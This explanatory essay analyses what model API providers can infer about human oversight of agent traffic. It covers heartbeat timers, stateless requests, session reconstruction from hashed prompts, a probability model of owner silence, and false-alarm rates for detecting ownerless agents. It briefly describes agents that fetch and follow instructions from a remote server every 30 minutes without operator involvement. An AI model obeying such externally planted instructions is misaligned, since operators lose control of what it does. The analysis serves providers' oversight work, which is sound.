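# Whether model API providers can tell if any human remains behind agent traffic

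## What a provider sees, and what it means for a human to remain

A model API provider is a company that runs AI models, whether or not it trained them, and answers requests from its customers' software. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of rules by which one program asks another for something.) Many of the requests come from agents, programs in which a model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it up and could stop it. The operator holds the API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill for each request. An agent with a valid key and a working means of payment can keep sending requests after its operator has stopped watching it or died. The question is what a provider can infer from the requests and the account about whether any human is still involved.

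In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a freelance programmer sets up an agent in January to watch an inbox and a few websites. It runs every 30 minutes, calls a model and pays from a prepaid balance. In March the programmer stops looking at it, and nobody else knows it exists. By September it has run about 8,800 more times.

The timing in this case is the default of a real program, OpenClaw, which Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues describe in *Form Without Function* (2026) as a persistent background process on the user's machine. A heartbeat is a timer in the harness, the program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools and sends the next request. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's manual, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt every half hour, day and night unless the operator sets active hours, telling it to read a checklist file and follow it. Deleting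 that file doesn't stop the timer, and the model then has to work out for itself whether anything needs doing. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the result to anyone. Other harnesses also have heartbeats. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* documents one for the Hermes agent that wakes an idle agent without any new incoming message, at intervals as short as 60 seconds.

In September, the provider would probably notice nothing that it would treat as a fault. The key is valid, the balance covers each charge and the requests are well formed. The traffic could also look the same if the programmer were reading the agent's notes every morning, because opening a file on one's own computer sends nothing to the provider.

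### One request, field by field

The two situations look alike because of what a request contains. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for requests to its Claude models, lists the fields. The body names a model and includes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from whoever built the application, and a list of messages, each with a role and some content. It also defines the tools the model can call, each with a name, usually a description, and a schema for the inputs. The customer may add an opaque identifier for the end user, which Anthropic asks customers to keep free of names, email addresses and phone numbers, and may attribute the request to another party the customer is acting for. Most of the remaining fields control things like the length, speed and format of the answer.

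None of the fields records the trigger, which is whatever started the work. It could be a person's message, a timer, an event or another agent.

The provider also records when each request arrives, using its own clock. A common summary of such times is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by their mean. It is near 0 for evenly spaced events and about 1 for random arrivals, but it can mislead when applied to agents. Suppose an agent wakes every half hour and sends five requests, five seconds apart. Each cycle then has four gaps of 5 seconds and one of 1,780 seconds, which gives a coefficient of about 2. That is burstier than random arrivals, even though a clock triggers every wake. The provider can see the regularity only after grouping the requests from each wake.

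That grouping takes work because the interface has no memory by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls it stateless, meaning that the harness sends the full conversation again each time. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Suppose the programmer types one sentence asking why last night's build failed. The first request holds the system prompt, the tool definitions and that sentence. The model replies with a call to a tool that reads a log file. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the block containing the call gives the tool's name, its input and an identifier for matching the result. The harness reads the file and sends a second request containing everything in the first one, the model's reply and the contents of the log. The model then calls the tool to read another file, and so on. A tool loop is the series of requests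 that the harness sends by itself after each tool result, with no new human input. The whole chain, in which each request continues the context of the one before, is a session.

If the loop makes twenty tool calls one after another, the provider receives 21 requests, and all of them contain the typed sentence. A message consists of a role and its content, so the sentence has no date. A sentence that someone typed in March looks the same when a harness resends it in September. The provider could date it only by finding it in records kept since March, and it has no such records for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs it does not store after answering. The history is also unverified, and Anthropic tells developers that earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude.

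Not all API use is stateless, but the exceptions are of limited help. Anthropic has a beta feature, message threads, in which the API keeps the conversation and the harness sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it cannot connect the wakes of an agent that runs every half hour. OpenAI offers stored conversations with a durable identifier that a customer can reuse across sessions, devices and jobs. A harness that uses one gives the provider a continuous record, but this is optional.

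*SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what the provider sees on Bailian, Alibaba's model-serving platform. The provider neither runs the agents nor sees their internal logic. Requests arrive without session information, and proxies may hide where they came from, so the researchers had to reconstruct sessions afterwards from overlaps between prompts. The traces include a user identifier, but one "user" may be a single person or a whole organisation.

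### What the label "user" means

Each message in a request has a role, which the application sets. The "user" role matters most here and, despite its name, can contain text that no person typed. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), a document on how its models should behave, describes the role as both the place for what end users type and "a catch-all" for any other data the model is to receive. The label marks a position in the prompt, and any program that can write there can fill it.

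Several kinds of software routinely write messages with the role "user". In Anthropic's format, a tool result goes back to the model in a "user" message, so nearly all the "user" messages in the broken-build example come from the harness. OpenClaw sends its heartbeat prompt verbatim as the user message. An agent that hands part of its job to a subagent can write the instruction that opens the subagent's session.

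Some of these are easy to tell from typing. Anthropic's tool results have their own block type, so a provider can count them without reading the text. A timer's prompt is harder to tell apart because it arrives as plain text in the same place as a typed message. A provider could recognize OpenClaw's default wording, but operators can replace it. OpenClaw flags these heartbeat runs internally and records the time of the last real message, so that heartbeats alone do not keep a session from expiring. That timestamp is about the most useful fact a provider could have, but the request format has no field for it.

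Even text that a human has clearly just written may not come from the agent's operator. OpenClaw agents that use Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, add an instruction to their heartbeat checklist to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to Moltbook's instructions in 40 days. After such a change, new wording could appear in the requests of many agents without their operators doing anything.

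### Five grades of involvement

"Is a human involved?" is too coarse a question for this evidence. At least five situations are worth keeping apart:

- A person types the instructions.
- A person approves what the agent proposes to do.
- A person watches the agent and can interrupt it.
- Nobody is watching, but someone is responsible for the agent and reachable.
- There is nobody.

Users can approve an agent's actions more or less closely. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes products in which a user can require approval for a given kind of action or always allow it. It acknowledges that people faced with dozens of approval prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user approves the whole plan at the start and can still step in later. A user who approves a plan and then leaves is no longer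 approving actions, only reachable, but the requests the provider receives may not change.

An agent is unattended when no person is currently taking part, though someone may be responsible and reachable. It is ownerless when no one is left who knows about it and would act if it went wrong. Every ownerless agent is unattended, but most unattended agents are presumably not ownerless, because someone started them and will come back. The question about abandoned agents therefore concerns the boundary between the last two situations in the list.

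Death is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing that boundary. The programmer in the opening case is alive but has forgotten the agent. If an operator dies but a colleague knows about the agent and has the password, the agent still has an owner in the relevant sense. The boundary can also be crossed in the other direction, since a billing email might remind the programmer that the agent is still running.

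The human activity a provider can see in requests is mostly typing and approving. A newly typed instruction appears in the prompt. An approval may appear as a delay between the model's proposal and the tool's result, although a slow tool causes the same delay. Someone watching the agent leaves no trace until they intervene. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that, wherever possible, a human review outputs before anyone uses them, and a customer could follow that advice fully without sending an extra request. Being responsible and reachable concerns what someone would do if something went wrong, so until something does, an agent with a responsible owner can send the same requests as an agent with none.

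The inference can also fail in the other direction. A small company's support chatbot might keep running on a website after the company has dissolved. Visitors would still type questions into it every day, so the provider would receive new, misspelled, unmistakably human text, even though nobody who could stop the agent knows it is running. A provider that sees a human sign, meaning any event visible to it that is more likely if a person is present, therefore always needs to ask which person the sign points to. A typed question is good evidence of a visitor, but a changed system prompt or a login to the account's console is better evidence of an operator.

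### Who sees what

The number of such signs a company sees depends on where it sits between the person and the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names the main routes to Claude: Anthropic's own apps, its API, cloud providers and authorised resellers, and products that other firms build on Claude. Another route is through routers, which pool requests from many customers and pass them on to various providers.

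| Route | Who sees prompts and timing | Who holds login and payment records | Signs of a person that can reach the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app or coding tool | The provider | The provider | Typed text, approvals, interruptions |
| Direct API | The provider | The provider, for the account holder | Text that the harness sends; console logins |
| Cloud company reselling the model (here, Claude Platform on AWS) | The provider | The cloud company | Text that the harness sends |
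| Router | The router, then the provider | The router | Text that the harness sends, under a hashed identity |

The first row provides by far the most information because there the provider wrote the harness. For example, Anthropic could report that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. A company that only answers API calls cannot directly count interruptions. How a provider uses data also varies by route. In a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic analyzed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations and a larger number from its chat app, but excluded all data from API customers.

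In the lower rows of the table, the records are split between companies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the native Anthropic platform through its own billing and authentication, so AWS holds the evidence that someone logged in or replaced an expired card, while Anthropic answers the prompts. Routers also use pseudonyms. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the router includes a customer's end-user identifier in a hash before sending anything upstream, and requests without an identifier share one identity for the whole account. The model provider may then be unable to tell whether such an account is one forgotten agent or a business with thousands of human users.

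Customers can narrow this down by sending identifiers, which OpenAI recommends for products with individual users but does not require. Vercel, another company that sits between customers and models, explains in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* that they tell the provider which end user a request belongs to without revealing who that is. They were built to isolate abuse and are little evidence that the user is present, because a timer working on the user's behalf can send the same identifier years after the user last looked. The fuller record described in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* has the same gap. A platform can register an end user, or a company to which it resells Claude, and can give an account status, a country and the date the customer signed up. These details are all optional, Anthropic has only the platform's word for them, and none shows when anyone last logged in.

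## What silence can prove: the probability argument

If a user profile had a last-login date, it would show that somebody was there on that day. How much it would show about today depends on how often that person normally logs in and how quickly people abandon their agents. The provider would have to infer from the absence of later logins whether anyone is still there. The calculation is fairly simple, but nobody has the numbers it requires.

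If a rewritten system prompt arrives on Tuesday, someone was probably involved that day, unless another program wrote it. No request can show as directly that nobody is involved. An agent whose owner reads its results every morning can send the same requests as one whose owner is gone, as in the freelance programmer's case. When that happens, any statistic the provider computes from the traffic will be the same for both agents, even after another year of traffic.

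*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets. The paper is design fiction built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, but it starts from the fact that no rule of present-day blockchains distinguishes a wallet whose owner is dead from one whose owner is asleep. Much the same is true of an API key. Unlike a blockchain, though, the provider usually holds an account with contact and payment details, where it can look for human signs that the traffic lacks. Even then, it can infer absence only when signs it had reason to expect don't appear.

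### A model of silence

In the simplest model, signs of a human arrive at random at an average rate L while an owner remains. Owners leave for good at rate M, and after that there are no more signs. The provider saw a sign at time zero and has seen none in the time s since then.

There are two ways to get this silence. The owner may have stayed the whole time without giving a sign, which has probability e^(−(L+M)s). Or the owner may have left at some point before s, having given no sign until then. Adding up the probabilities for every possible moment of departure gives (M/(L+M)) × (1 − e^(−(L+M)s)). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the owner remains is the probability of staying silently divided by the total probability of silence. This simplifies to:

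P(owner remains) = 1 / (1 + (M/(L+M)) × (e^((L+M)s) − 1))

Suppose M is 0.01 a week, which means that owners stay for 100 weeks on average and about 40% leave within a year. Consider 10,000 agents whose owners all gave a sign today and normally give one a week. After four weeks, about 176 of these owners will still be there but will have given no further sign, and about 97 will have left without giving one. The probability that an owner who has been silent for four weeks is still there is therefore 176/273, or about 0.64. After eight weeks, the numbers are about 3 and 99, and the probability is about 0.03.

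Eight weeks of silence is much weaker evidence that the owner has left if the owner normally gives a sign only once a year. The table shows the probability that the owner remains, still with M at 0.01 a week. In the last column, the provider expects no signs from the owner at all, so the probability falls only because owners leave over time.

| Weeks since the last human sign | One sign a week expected | One sign a year expected | No signs expected |
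|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 26 | under 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 52 | under 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

For the owner who gives a sign once a year, eight weeks of silence is almost no evidence that the owner is gone. The probability that the owner remains has fallen to 0.92, but it would have fallen to 0.92 in that time even if no one had checked for signs. It drops below one half after about 47 weeks of silence, compared with less than five weeks for the owner who gives a sign every week.

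The provider often won't know how frequently an owner normally gives a sign. Suppose that half of all owners give one weekly and the other half give one yearly. After eight weeks of silence, the probability that an owner picked from this mixture remains is 0.91, close to the figure for yearly owners alone. Nearly all the weekly owners who remain have given another sign by then, so the agents that are still silent mostly belong to people who rarely touch them. A long silence is therefore often better evidence about the owner's habits than about whether the owner remains.

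### Customers who stop buying

Marketing researchers derived this formula decades ago for shops whose customers leave without telling anyone. *Counting Your Customers* (Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo, 1987) shows how to compute the probability that a customer is still active from the number and timing of their past purchases. *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions* (Fader and Hardie, 2005) gives a simpler derivation. For a customer whose rates are known, the result is the silence formula with purchases in place of human signs.

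Marketing's Pareto/NBD model assumes that a customer buys at random moments, at a steady average rate, until some unobserved time when they become permanently inactive. Buying rates and dropout rates vary from customer to customer, independently of each other. If a customer's rates are known, the probability that they are still active depends only on the time since their last purchase. In practice the rates aren't known, so the probability also depends on the number of past purchases, which is evidence of how often the customer buys.

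The independence assumption looks doubtful for agents, because a hobbyist who adjusts an agent every evening may well lose interest sooner than a company that set up a reliable nightly job and touches it once a year. The assumption of random timing is also a problem. Ghosh and Schein (2026), in *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models*, note that real purchases are often more regular or more clumped than random ones. Consequently, *Predicting Customer Lifetime Values* (2021) explains, a regular customer who is overdue is much more likely to have gone than an irregular one.

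People who work on agents probably do so in bursts. Suppose someone types 52 instructions in a year, all of them on two weekends six months apart. The average is one a week, and after eight weeks of silence, a model that assumes random timing would give a probability of 0.03 that the owner remains. If the provider counts each weekend as a single sign of the owner, the rate is two a year and the probability is about 0.91.

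*“Counting Your Customers” the Easy Way* (Fader, Hardie and Lee, 2003) makes the model easier to compute by assuming that customers can drop out only immediately after a purchase. The first purchase doesn't count as a chance to drop out, so the model gives customers who never buy again a 100% probability of being active, however long they have been silent. If we treat setting up an agent as the first purchase, everyone who set one up and never returned would count as still present. The original model allows people to leave at any time and is better suited to the question.

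Fader and colleagues fitted both models to 39 weeks of data on 2,357 customers of CDNOW, an online music shop, and predicted the next 39 weeks. Both models forecast total repeat purchases well. The Pareto/NBD forecast was 2% too low and the newer model's was 4% too low. The 1,411 silent customers, who had made no repeat purchase in the first period, are more relevant here. They made 334 purchases in the second period, 18% of the total, or an average of 0.24 each. The Pareto/NBD model predicted 0.14 each, and the newer model, which counts them all as active, predicted 0.23.

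It is unclear whether such a model would serve a provider much better than a simple cut-off. In *Taking Heuristics Seriously*, Gigerenzer (2016) reports that Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested a rule used by airline managers, who called a customer inactive after nine months without a purchase. The rule classified 77% of the airline's customers correctly, compared with 74% for the Pareto/NBD model. The cut-off was also more accurate for a clothing retailer (83% compared with 75%), and the two methods were equally accurate for an online CD retailer. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found instead that the model was better at identifying active customers, but that its forecasts of when a customer would next buy were too inaccurate to use.

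The disagreement matters less for agents than it might seem. If all owners have the same L and M, the probability depends only on the length of the silence, so any threshold on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on silence. The model can improve on a single cut-off only by setting different ones for different owners, which requires a history of signs from each owner, and someone who set up an agent and walked away has left only one sign.

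A provider has far more data on requests than on human signs. Putting the requests into the model instead would go badly wrong, because an agent can keep sending them after its owner has gone. The freelance programmer's agent wakes every half hour, or 336 times a week. If the provider treated each wake as a purchase and kept M at 0.01 a week, then half an hour after the latest wake the formula would put the probability that the owner remains at 0.99995, even if the programmer had died.

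The customer models work because dead customers buy nothing. An event multiplies the odds that the owner remains by how often it happens with an owner divided by how often it happens without one. A purchase never happens without a customer, so a single purchase proves that the customer was there at that moment. A heartbeat is equally frequent with or without an owner, so the ratio is 1, and even a million heartbeats don't change the odds. If the heartbeats stop, the provider learns that something has happened to the computer, the key or the payment method, or that somebody has switched the agent off, but not whether anyone was watching beforehand.

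### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a good test for ownerless agents would mostly flag agents that have owners if few agents are ownerless. Suppose a provider has a million active keys, each used by one agent, and 0.5% of the agents are ownerless. Its detector flags 90% of the ownerless agents (the sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (the specificity). These numbers are invented, and the specificity is probably generous. The detector flags 4,500 of the 5,000 ownerless agents, but also 49,750 of the 995,000 agents that have owners. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 8%, or one in twelve.

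Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate because innocent records so greatly outnumber intrusions.

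The same is true of the million keys. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would improve its precision only from 8% to 9%. Raising its specificity from 95% to 99.5% instead would improve precision to about 47%. Axelsson doubted that even this would satisfy the people who have to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and similar plants suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

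How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. If it emails each flagged customer, 49,750 mistakes may be tolerable. If it suspends their keys, it breaks the software of 49,750 customers to stop 4,500 abandoned agents, some of which may be harmless, such as those that only check an empty inbox.

### Combining signals

One remedy is to require several signals to agree. If two detectors are each as good as the one above and make their errors independently, only 0.25% of the agents with owners trigger both. The table shows the effect. Its last row covers the case where the errors are not independent and the second detector also flags half of the agents that the first wrongly flagged.

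| Flags required | Ownerless agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4,500 | 49,750 | 8% |
| Two detectors, independent errors | 4,050 | 2,488 | 62% |
| Three detectors, independent errors | 3,645 | 124 | 97% |
| Two detectors, overlapping false alarms | 4,050 | 24,875 | 14% |

Independent signals are extremely valuable, and requiring three of them adds only a moderate number of missed cases. But I expect signals from agent traffic to look more like the last row.

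A job that produces a report every night contains no freshly typed text, repeats the same prompt and keeps running at weekends. Separate detectors for these three features would all flag the job, because all three features result from nobody taking part in the work.

This limits what such signals can achieve, even in combination. Suppose that 400,000 of the million agents run unattended, including all 5,000 ownerless ones. If a provider combined enough signals to identify the unattended agents perfectly, only 1.25% of them would be ownerless. That percentage falls as more businesses run pipelines without people. To do better, the provider needs evidence that differs between unattended agents with owners and those without, such as whether anyone replaces an expired card.

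Waiting can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long to wait before responding to alarms, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. For agents, waiting helps if it gives an owner more chances to appear. Running the same test on unchanging traffic every day for a month gives 30 results but hardly more evidence than the first result alone.

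A provider can ask the owner to confirm that they are still there. The fictional standard in Hu and Fangting similarly gives a person whom the system has declared dead a period in which to prove otherwise. Silence after a direct question is stronger evidence that the owner is gone than ordinary silence. The owner who gives a sign once a year and has been quiet for eight weeks has a 0.92 probability of remaining. If 80% of owners who remain would answer an email, one unanswered email lowers that probability to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.31 if the two failures are independent. They often won't be, because an owner who has changed address misses both emails. A reply isn't conclusive either, because the freelance programmer's agent watches an inbox and might answer the email itself.

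### Rates that nobody has measured

All of these calculations depend on L, M and the base rate, which is the share of agents that are ownerless. To measure them directly, a provider would need a set of agents for which it knew whether an owner remained and, if not, when the owner had left. Ordinary records don't contain this information, because an owner who forgets about an agent doesn't report it.

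Customer analysts have the same gap in their data and mostly work around it. *Customer-Base Analysis and Latent Attrition Models*, a textbook chapter, describes models that treat a customer's departure as a hidden event and infer its probability from the purchase history. A provider could likewise fit the silence model to its records of human signs to estimate L and M. But the estimate of M would be the rate at which people stop giving signs, which may be quite different from the rate at which they leave. If someone finished adjusting an agent and then read its reports every day for five years, the model would treat them as having left at the start of those five years.

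For a shop, this confusion is mostly harmless, because a customer who will never buy again is lost to it even if they still walk past the window. The shop can also check its forecasts against later purchases, as Fader and colleagues did. A provider could check its model against later logins, but this would test only whether the model predicts logins. Ghosh and Schein could check their estimates of hidden quantities only in simulated data, where they had set the true values themselves. A simulation of agents would have the same limitation, since the provider would have chosen the departure rate.

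The base rate is no easier to estimate. With the detector above, precision would be about 2% at a base rate of 0.1% and about 49% at a base rate of 5%. The provider can't determine the base rate by counting flags. It would see 54,250 flags if 0.5% of agents were ownerless and the detector worked as described, but it would see about the same number if no agents were ownerless and the false-alarm rate were 5.4% instead of 5%. To tell these cases apart, the provider would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which again requires labels.

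A survey would narrow the search but wouldn't identify the ownerless agents. Suppose the provider picks 1,000 keys at random and writes to their owners. At a base rate of 0.5%, about five of the keys belong to ownerless agents. If a fifth of the other 995 owners ignore the message, about 204 accounts won't have replied, and the provider would have to investigate them individually to find the five.

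## What serving logs show about turns, repetition and daily rhythm

Before contacting anyone, a provider can check the serving logs it already has for every key. These record when each request arrived, which account sent it, and how long the prompt and answer were. Several companies have published studies of their logs, done mainly to learn how to run their machines more cheaply. A server can skip text it has already processed if it keeps the intermediate results, called the KV cache. The cache takes up scarce memory, so engineers want to know when a session's next request will arrive, which depends heavily on whether a person or a program will send it. None of the studies was designed to detect people, but several measured human involvement.

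### Rebuilding sessions without reading them

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the sessions on Alibaba's Bailian platform from two traces. The traces cover 10:00 to 12:00 on Friday 29 May 2026, on two clusters that serve only subscribers to a coding-agent product. Each record gives the arrival time, an opaque user identifier, the lengths of the prompt and answer, and a turn number. In place of the prompt's text, it has one hash for each block of 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A hash is a code computed from the text, and identical blocks have identical hashes, so the researchers could compare prompts without reading them.

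They link a request to an earlier one if it meets these conditions:

- Both requests come from the same user.
- The later request's turn number is one higher.
- The later request's sequence of hashes begins with the earlier request's whole sequence.

A provider can work out the turn number by counting the earlier messages in the prompt. This works when the harness only adds to the conversation, so that each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one.

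The table shows an invented log from one user. Each letter stands for the hash of one block, and the last column lists events the log doesn't record.

| Request | Arrival | Turn | Hashed prompt | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | 1 | A B | none | A person asks for a bug fix |
| 2 | 10:00:09 | 2 | A B C | 1 | The harness returns a file |
| 3 | 10:00:15 | 1 | A D | none | The agent starts a subagent |
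| 4 | 10:00:21 | 3 | A B C E | 2 | The harness returns a test result |
| 5 | 10:00:24 | 2 | A D F | 3 | The harness returns a search result to the subagent |
| 6 | 10:14:40 | 4 | A B C E G | 4 | The person comes back and types |
| 7 | 10:14:52 | 5 | A B C E G H | 6 | The harness asks for a summary of the session |
| 8 | 10:15:20 | 1 | A J | none | The harness carries on from the summary |

Requests 1, 3 and 8 have turn number 1, so each starts a session. Request 5 has turn number 2, so its parent could be request 1 or request 3. Its prompt, A D F, begins with request 3's A D and not request 1's A B, so its parent is request 3. The rule ignores delays, so it links request 6 to request 4 even though they arrive more than 14 minutes apart. Linking every request this way gives three sessions: 1-2-4-6-7, 3-5, and 8 by itself.

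All eight requests come from one person's work on one bug. The subagent has a separate session because it starts from its own instruction. Request 8 is cut off from the earlier requests by compaction, in which a harness replaces a long history with a summary to save space. Someone looking only at request 8's session would not know that a person had typed an instruction 40 seconds earlier.

The rule can also produce false links. If a job sends the same opening prompt every half hour, the second request of each run matches the first request of every earlier run as well as its own. Choosing the most recent match would usually solve this, but Wang and colleagues don't say how they resolve ties. They also don't report testing the rule on sessions with known identifiers.

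The rebuilt sessions average 2.3 requests, while the comparison set, an open collection of sessions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, averages 33. Compaction, subagents and the two-hour window would all make sessions look shorter than they were, but it is unclear how much of the difference they explain.

Other logs suggest that harnesses often do more than add text. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from four Microsoft 365 applications. One of them, Deep Research, answers a question through a long series of searches and model calls. In 90.9% of its sessions with more than one call, at least one prompt is shorter than the one before it, and at the median reduction the new prompt is 23.7% as long as the previous one. A shorter prompt can't begin with the whole of a longer one, so Bailian's rule would not link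 those two calls, although it might link the later one to a still earlier call.

The link may also break just when a person steps in. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses Codex and Claude Code logs from 43 developers' own computers, covering about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 model calls. Unlike a provider's logs, these record whether each call followed a user message or a tool result. In Codex, the prompt became shorter at 31% of calls that followed a user message, but only 1% of those that followed a tool result. Bailian's rule would therefore lose the session at nearly a third of the points where a user gave a new instruction.

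The shortening of the prompt could itself be a sign of a human, and a provider could detect it from prompt lengths alone. User messages precede only 8% of these Codex calls but about 74% of the calls where the prompt shrank. But this pattern depends on how one harness manages its history, which could change with the next update. A script that feeds Codex its instructions would presumably cause the same shortening.

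### What a trigger label means

Wang and colleagues label each request with one of three triggers. A "user" request comes from a human. The agent sends "agent" requests automatically and "compaction" requests to get a summary. In the invented log, requests 1 and 6 are user-triggered, request 7 is compaction, and the other five are agent-triggered. Most requests in both real traces are agent-triggered.

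The paper doesn't explain how the requests got these labels. Hashes don't distinguish a typed sentence from a tool result, so the requests were presumably labelled before hashing. One plausible method is to check the last message in the prompt. A tool result would mean "agent", plain text would mean "user", and a harness's standard request for a summary would mean "compaction". If Bailian does this, request 3 in the invented log would be labelled "user", because a subagent's opening instruction is plain text in the "user" role. The freelance programmer's agent would also appear to have a human typing to it 48 times a day. Wang and colleagues mention OpenClaw as an example of a harness whose sessions share an opening prompt, so their data may include real heartbeats.

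Microsoft had better information because it runs the applications. Its logs contain session identifiers and, for Deep Research and Enterprise Chat, a usable count of user turns. Arya and colleagues could therefore measure how many model calls each application made by itself, without new human input:

| | Deep Research | Enterprise Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made without new human input | 89.3% | 59.9% |
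| Model calls per user turn | 9.38 | 2.49 |
| User turns per session | 2.62 | 2.29 |

People contribute slightly more turns to Deep Research sessions (last row), even though a higher share of the calls is automatic (first row). The share is higher only because each human request sets off more automatic calls. The same is probably true of coding agents. Arya and colleagues compare their data with a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that covers 761 million calls in 13.5 million sessions, or about 56 calls per session. Even if a person typed five instructions in every session, 91% of the calls would be automatic. A high share of automatic calls is therefore poor evidence that no person is involved.

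Even a company that runs the application has gaps in its records. A third Microsoft application, Enterprise Assistant, had an empty turn counter, so Arya and colleagues could not measure its automatic calls. Of the 104 million Enterprise Chat calls, only about 75 million had a valid session identifier.

### Human delay

People are usually slower than tools, so a provider might look for pauses long enough to suggest a person. Three sets of logs allow a comparison. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the third, from a general-purpose agent platform at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

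| Logs | Median interval for user input | Median interval for automatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Zhu and colleagues) | 1.4 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Deep Research (Arya and colleagues) | 125 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Enterprise Chat (Arya and colleagues) | 146.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Ant Group's platform (Zheng and colleagues) | 17.0 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

The studies measure different intervals, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Zhu and colleagues measure how long a person takes to send the next message and how long each tool runs. Arya and colleagues measure the gap since the session's previous model call, and Zheng and colleagues measure the time from the start of one request to the start of the next.

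User input takes longer in every row, but on Ant's platform the intervals for user messages and tool loops overlap a great deal. Half of those for user messages are shorter than 17 seconds, and a tenth of those in tool loops are longer than 51 seconds. There is also no agreed length for a human pause. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats gaps of 2 to 5 seconds in an existing trace of tool-using agents as human thinking time, and removes them to simulate agents that run without oversight. In the other logs, gaps that long would be ordinary between automatic steps.

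A provider can use these intervals only if it knows which calls belong to the same session. If it pools every gap within sessions, the median is 8.4 seconds in Deep Research and 7.9 seconds in Enterprise Chat, although a person starts the next call after 7% of gaps in Deep Research and 27% in Enterprise Chat. Human pauses show up mainly in total idle time, accounting for 92.6% of it in Deep Research and 97.3% in Enterprise Chat.

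Very long pauses are more informative, but even they remain ambiguous because tool calls are so common. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, about 314,000 model calls followed a tool result and about 34,000 followed a user message later in a session. Roughly 1% of tool runs took longer than 3.6 minutes. Human waits had a median of 1.4 minutes and a tenth of them exceeded 20.6 minutes, so between 10% and 50% were longer than 3.6 minutes. If we count one wait per call, people caused between about 52% and 84% of the pauses above that length.

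That estimate applies to 43 developers who were using their agents. The timer would cause every half-hour pause in the traffic of the freelance programmer's forgotten agent. A pause is good evidence of a person only if nothing else in the session would have caused one.

Cache misses depend on the same pauses, so they cluster where people read, think and type. In a cache miss, the server has discarded the saved results and must process the old text again. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the cache supplied 97.5% of the prompt tokens after a tool result but only 84.4% after a user message. Misses began to appear after about five minutes of inactivity, and almost every call missed the cache after an hour.

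A cache miss, though, adds little evidence of a human beyond the pause that caused it, which is already in the log. An agent's half-hourly heartbeat can cause a miss just as a person's half-hour lunch can. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that harnesses could send periodic requests to keep the cache alive while a person is thinking. If they did, the misses would disappear, and the log would show evenly spaced machine requests while someone was reading the output.

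Some human input causes no pause. When a developer typed a message while the agent was still working, the coding tools delivered it with the next tool result, and Zhu and colleagues counted that call as tool-initiated. A provider that relied on delays to detect people would miss someone who was watching closely enough to interrupt.

Approvals are also hard to isolate. For about 253,000 Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues compared the time until the result arrived with the running time that Codex reported. The unexplained difference totaled 77.8 of 418.1 hours, with a median of 0.13 seconds per call and a 99th percentile of 10 seconds. They suspect that approval of commands, by a person or automatically, accounts for some of the longest delays. A model provider sees only the total gap, but it might identify approvals better if it could predict how long each tool should take. CacheWise, a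 system that Zhu and colleagues discuss, uses details of tool calls to predict when a server can discard a coding session's cache. A wait much longer than such a prediction could mean an approval or just a slow test.

Tools that only ask the user a question provide a more direct sign. On Ant's platform, the median wait after such a call was 47 seconds, and 99% of the waits ended within about 25 minutes. Providers need the tool's name to identify these waits, because timing alone would not be enough. About 7% of the waits for a person's answer lasted more than five minutes, as did about 7% of the waits for a subagent. Questions to users make up only 0.4% of all tool calls on the platform and less than 0.1% in tasks that start automatically.

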